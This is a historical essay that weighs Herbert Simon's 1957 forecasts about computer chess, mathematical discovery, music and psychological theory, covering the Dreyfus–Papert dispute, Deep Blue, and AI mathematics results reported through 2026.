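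The context is an argument from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its relative advantage is greatest or its disadvantage least. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at digging ditches. It may still be more economical to use the machine for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage where rough surroundings call for flexibility, as in some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. He also included some face-to-face services and some "nonprogrammed" problem solving.

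Muehlhauser is right that Simon did not expect people to run out of work. But comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything, so the argument doesn't limit what Simon thought machines would be able to do. He put the two claims in separate sentences, one beginning "Technologically" and the next "Economically", and the phrase "any work" appears in the first. The mention of nonprogrammed problem solving is more of a qualification, since he had told the banquet that heuristic programs would open up problems of that sort.

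Muehlhauser also finds the 1957 claim about "a visible future" unclear, but he thinks it sounds as if Simon expected very general systems within a few decades, especially when read with the ten-year forecasts. Minsky seems to have understood Simon that way. In 1961, Minsky wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

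Other specialists were more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and made no claim to be a computer expert, listed things that computers did badly. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

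Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, held a view similar to Pierce's. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages efficiently might need a different kind of computer, whose components worked in groups and had no simple individual jobs. Two years later he described AI research as wildcat drilling, with "many dry holes, a few gushers". He did expect remarkable advances in heuristic programming, but over "ten or twenty years".

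### The group's chess program

Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to their original project, chess, and had a program in 1958. This was after the talk, so the program's play was not part of the evidence for the forecast.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, later gave rough figures that show why chess was so hard. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, compared with about 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, sequences in chess but only 7<sup>6</sup>, or about 118,000, in checkers. Chess programs therefore had to select a few plausible moves at each stage, which risked missing the best one. LT had the same problem with subproblems.

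The 1958 program played badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that it lost "its five or six poor games", and in 1960 a ten-year-old child beat it. Papert objected that nobody had finished debugging the program, but he did not dispute the result. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves called the level of machine chess "mediocre" in an article dated February 1963. On the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, someone who had read the group's articles on chess recalls laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess". The writer misdates the talk to 1956, so the memory may not be exact.

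### Dreyfus's critique and Papert's answer

Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, made the child's victory famous. RAND published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had made quicksilver and many beautifully coloured solutions but no gold. He thought the field had a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties, and that its limits were close. He wrote that some kinds of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

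One of Hubert Dreyfus's arguments was about betting on horses. A horse's form is not enough to pick a winner, because the horse may be allergic to goldenrod or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. The facts that might matter are endless, so a machine that tried to check them all would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus at length and rudely in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft marked "not for distribution". He pointed out that people also leave things out and sometimes do worse than other people, and argued that Dreyfus was asking machines for an infallibility that no human has. He also complained that Dreyfus concluded from one algorithm's failure that a problem had no solution, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the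 first decade.

Papert was right that an occasional mistake doesn't separate machines from people. But he didn't address the harder problem of how people think of the jockey's quarrel when it matters without first going through every other fact. LT had no good way to pick out what was relevant even from a list of 56 axioms and theorems.

Dreyfus also accused Simon of hiding failure by giving the impression, in an article of October 1962, that the chess forecast was "almost realized". Papert's defence on this point is convincing. The article described an experiment in which people, not computers, followed a set of rules for finding checkmates in positions taken from chess books. Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy. The results gave some support to the idea that simple rules can find moves that look creative, but the rules would have been a very small part of a chess-playing machine.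 The frank article on machine chess followed four months later.

The mathematics forecast led to a similar quarrel, over a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof adds a line down the middle. This one compares the triangle ABC with itself read in the opposite order, as ACB. AB equals AC, the angle at A is shared, and AC equals AB, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, credited this proof to a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM and wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had given it in about AD 300.

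No program had found the proof either. According to Papert, it came from testing Minsky's geometry rules by hand at Dartmouth, and the story was exaggerated as it spread. Gelernter, whose program was proving harder theorems by 1958, did not mention this one. Papert treated the episode as another example of Dreyfus's poor scholarship, and he did catch Dreyfus cutting a sentence in which Ashby said how simple the proof was. But Ashby was still wrong about who found the proof and whether it was new, so Dreyfus had found a real exaggeration, made by Ashby rather than Simon.

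### Dreyfus against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program could consider every legal move for the first few levels of its search and become more selective further down, which protected it from the short traps that catch novices. Dreyfus lost and was, by Papert's account, "very roundly trounced". The newsletter SIGART printed the game with a single comment, taken from Dreyfus's 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

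Dreyfus replied indignantly that this had been a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. Taken alone, the sentence can be read that way. But Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the field was near its limits, and had written that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus's way of judging the field's limits had already failed once. If it was not significant because it had not won the world championship, Papert argued, then Dreyfus was denying only that machines would be better than nearly all people, and AI researchers could be optimistic without believing that.

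The game was weaker evidence for Simon's forecast, since beating a philosopher is very different from beating the world champion. Papert claimed only that Mac Hack played "creditably good tournament chess". The ten years Simon had allowed ended that November.

Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report almost fifty years later, expecting it to be poor, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers who answered Dreyfus often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser acknowledges that he had the benefit of hindsight, and he doesn't say which arguments persuaded him. He thinks Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the time.

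Much of what Dreyfus wrote is defensible on that reading, but it doesn't fit every passage. In a 1967 paper he wrote that intelligent behaviour could not come from the digital computer, the only all-purpose, high-speed device anyone knew how to design, and in the 1965 report he listed chess among the problems that needed a different kind of machine. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was a digital computer. Shannon had made a similar suggestion about hardware in 1961, but said only that some problems "may require" a different machine.

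## How the forecasts fared, 1967–2026

When Simon's ten years ended on 14 November 1967, the world chess champion was still a human, Tigran Petrosian. No computer had found an important theorem, and few psychologists wrote their theories as programs. Simon nevertheless told Stewart in 1994 that, apart from a possible quibble over psychology, only the chess forecast had missed its deadline.

### Chess

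Mac Hack, which beat Dreyfus, was among the strongest chess programs of 1967 and the first to beat a person in a tournament game, but it played at about the level of an ordinary club member.

The work that led to the first computer victory over a world chess champion began at Simon's own university, Carnegie Mellon. Murray Campbell, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Thomas Anantharaman were graduate students there when they built Deep Thought as a side project. It became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game, but in 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat it easily in two games. IBM then hired members of the group to build a successor, Deep Blue. In an interview for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that the group thought they were a few years from beating the champion, while other researchers expected it to take decades. Deep Blue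 lost a six-game match to Kasparov in 1996, winning one game, and beat him 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997.

Deep Blue did not become world champion, because its match with Kasparov was not for the title, which he kept until he lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000. Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred computers, and world championships are contests between people. But if that exception were enough to make the forecast correct, it could never have failed, however badly computers played. A fairer test is whether a computer could beat the best human player.

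By that test, 1997 is the earliest defensible date, though one match won by a single point is weak evidence. Campbell expected a draw even before the last game, and IBM refused Kasparov a rematch. Later results removed the doubt. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed champion, 4–2 without losing a game, and today's programs are far stronger than any person.

Simon had expected a computer to win at chess by using strong players' rules of thumb. He told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. MATER, a program he and George Baylor wrote in the 1960s to find checkmates, kept to the same limit, he said. Deep Blue examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. A supercomputer did part of each calculation and passed the rest to chips that IBM had designed only for chess. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers,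 as saying that it played "through sheer speed of calculation".

*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) presents two opposing views of Deep Blue's win. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly and that brute calculation had beaten him. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata thought that chess knowledge mattered more than speed.

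Simon and Munakata concluded that most of Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches came from knowledge, such as valuing a bishop differently depending on where the pawns stood. IBM had also doubled the machine's speed, but they argued that this could not explain the qualitative change that the grandmasters watching saw in its play. Deep Blue used alpha-beta, which stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply good enough to rule the move out. (The Chess Programming Wiki lists Newell and Simon among several people who invented it independently.) With this and other short cuts, each position led on average to four or five more, so doubling the speed let the machine look only about half a turn further ahead.

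Campbell's account partly supports Simon and Munakata, since his team had also enabled the chips to recognise more kinds of position. But their argument explains only how Deep Blue improved in a year, not how it reached championship level. By their own figures, it examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes available for an average move, while a person almost never examines more than 1,000.

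Later programs searched more selectively, though they did not learn this from people. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network learned which moves were worth examining, so the program examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with tens of millions for the best conventional program. Simon was therefore partly right about selective search, but wrong to expect that human experts would have to supply the rules for selecting moves.

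### Mathematics

Simon could point to one theorem that met the deadline. In 1966 a program in Princeton called SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics) was working on a problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, while its users watched and steered it. They noticed that a formula it had derived answered an open question from a recent paper, and the result became known as SAM's lemma. The program had proved something new, but the question was minor, and people had to recognise that the formula answered it. Simon told Stewart that "a significant mathematical theorem" had arrived in time, but he didn't name it. His summary of the forecast left out the words "discover" and "new".

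The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976 with the help of a computer, was certainly important, but the computer did not discover it. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised an argument that reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, then used a computer to check them.

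The Robbins problem was closer to LT's own subject. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra, which treats "not" and "or" as operations like those of arithmetic, follow from three equations. Two of them allow the terms of an "or" to be reordered and regrouped. The third is:

not-(not-(p or q) or not-(p or not-q)) = p.

Neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski could settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, took about eight days of computing to prove that the answer is yes. McCune had set up the search, but the program found the steps of the proof itself. A generous judge could therefore say that the mathematics forecast came true in 1996, a year before Deep Blue's win. But a person had posed the conjecture, and little else in mathematics depended on it.

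AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but Olympiad problems already have solutions. According to Lean FRO, which develops proof-checking software, people working with AI had begun to solve open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős by January 2026. About 50 were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone* reports that several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise.

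The first result that clearly qualifies came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and moving them to form two equilateral triangles with a shared side gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n.

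- **Discover:** Erdős asked the question, but the model proved the opposite of what he had conjectured. It was not just supplying a proof for a statement that a mathematician had already proposed.
- **Prove:** The proof came in response to what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls a straightforward query to a chatbot. Unlike SAM's users, nobody had to steer the model.
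- **Important:** The same article judged it the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have published had people done the work alone. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself".

A bigger result soon followed. In September OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The New York Times, 2026). Mathematicians told Brumfiel that the solution was not teaching them much (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). That is a reason to want a better explanation,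 but Simon's forecast called only for an important theorem and did not require the proof to be enlightening.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released 722 papers on 372 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the papers came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had withdrawn three proofs by the time they wrote.

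One of the October results concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis (RH) of 1859 is that these real parts all equal 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, though this took more than its standard procedure. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

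On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, then released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, whereas LT's longest proofs in its main trial had three steps. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement and several independent checkers had accepted it.

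The Riemann hypothesis is easily important enough for Simon's forecast, but it matches his wording less directly than the unit distance result does, because the statement was 167 years old and Alpöge had guided the work. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) quotes Alpöge's note, which describes a discovery made "working with Claude", so the credit is shared. This hardly mattered for the forecast, because the unit distance result had already met it six months earlier, more than 58 years after the deadline.

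### Music

Computer-composed music already existed when Simon made his forecast about it. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the ILLIAC computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, and musicians had performed part of it in August 1956, the month of LT's first proof. For much of the piece, the computer generated notes at random and rejected those that broke rules of composition.

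Simon thought this work met the forecast. He told Stewart that he had played recordings of the suite and of the later *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without identifying them, and they had found the music aesthetically interesting. "So what's subjective?" he asked. Hiding the composer was a good precaution, but the test was informal, and Simon chose the judges for his own forecast. He also said in his defence that he "didn't say it had to be great music". That is fair, but he had forecast that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value", which is more than finding the music interesting.

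David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, produced a stronger candidate, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which he developed from the 1980s. The program broke a composer's works into fragments, looked for characteristic patterns and recombined the fragments into new pieces. Its imitation of a Chopin mazurka impressed and disturbed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces and mistook the program's piece for Bach.

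The Oregon vote shows that the program could imitate Bach, but it does not show that critics valued the music. Hofstadter's reaction is better evidence on that point, although he was not a music critic and some musicians found the program's pieces lifeless. Cope also chose the works the program drew on and selected which of its many pieces to present, so part of the musical judgement was his.

Evidence from current AI music generators has the same weakness. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. That November, an AI-generated country song topped one of Billboard's download charts. Listeners may fail to identify a song's origin because it resembles a lot of ordinary music, and people may buy a song that critics dislike. Computers can clearly write music that people enjoy, but neither result shows that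 critics accept it as having considerable aesthetic value. Of the four forecasts, this is the hardest to put a date on, partly because Simon never said how many critics would have to agree.

### Psychology

The psychology forecast had the most organised support. In the summer of 1958 Newell and Simon ran a three-week institute at RAND, where 17 psychologists and 3 sociologists learned to write programs in IPL and run them on JOHNNIAC. Newell and Simon recalled in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* that about a third of the participants were still working at one o'clock one morning. One team simulated how people guess in a simple choice experiment, and another produced a grammatical English sentence. The participants agreed that programming languages were a natural way to state psychological theories precisely.

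Few of their colleagues took up cognitive simulation. George Miller, who taught at the institute, later co-founded Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which had its own computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the centre's annual reports that it had run no cognitive simulations as late as 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at Carnegie, where there was money for simulation from about 1961, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

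Newell supplied some of the best evidence that the forecast had failed. In a 1973 paper, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, he complained that psychologists kept explaining their findings in terms of opposites, such as nature or nurture and serial or parallel processing, which he thought made matters "muddier and muddier". He would have had little reason to complain if most psychological theories had been programs by then.

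Computing ideas spread more widely from the late 1970s, once psychologists had personal computers in their laboratories. Some researchers also built cognitive architectures, programs that model the mind's basic machinery and apply it to many tasks. Newell developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon developed ACT-R, which predicts, for example, how long people take to answer and what mistakes they make. Simon had this kind of theory in mind, but cognitive architectures remained a specialty.

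Simon also counted qualitative statements about programs, which allows a more generous reading of his forecast. Psychologists now routinely describe memory as encoding, storing and retrieving information. If such descriptions count, the forecast may have come true for the study of memory and reasoning by the 1980s. But Simon's forecast covered most theories in psychology, and most theories in social, clinical and personality psychology have never taken the form of programs or statements about them. Simon conceded only that "we could quibble about the word *most*".

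Newer programs don't necessarily help Simon's case. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than most specialised models. But in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon also wanted a theory to explain which processes a person uses, and accurate prediction doesn't explain those by itself.

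### Simon's verdict and Berliner's

Simon never disowned the forecasts. In an email exchange about where the chess forecast had appeared (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again.

In 1994 Simon defended his chess forecast by saying he had been wrong only "by a factor of four". He then expected the win to take 40 years in all, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost exactly on that schedule. Gobet writes in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon considered the error rather small. It is small if the question was whether computers would ever play so well, which Dreyfus had doubted, but Simon had named ten years, and anyone who had planned around that date would have waited another thirty. His forecast for mathematics was off by a factor of nearly seven, counting from 1957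 to the unit distance result.

Gobet, who had worked with Simon, also recalls that Simon was pleased by Deep Blue's victory but disappointed that it had won by brute force instead of heuristic search. This verdict is franker than the one in Simon's article with Munakata, where the two had stressed Deep Blue's knowledge.

Hans Berliner, the reader who had laughed at the chess forecast, was a world correspondence chess champion who later studied under Newell and Simon at Carnegie Mellon. In a memoir on the Chess Programming Wiki, he wrote that making such a prediction "was not a very scientific thing to do", because the group's program had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses. That program came after the talk, so Simon had even less evidence than Berliner supposed.

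When Berliner raised the forecasts with him, Simon replied that such predictions were important because they galvanised a field towards its goals, and he mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. This is hard to reconcile with the excuse he gave Stewart for missing the chess deadline, which was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, "and there wasn't".
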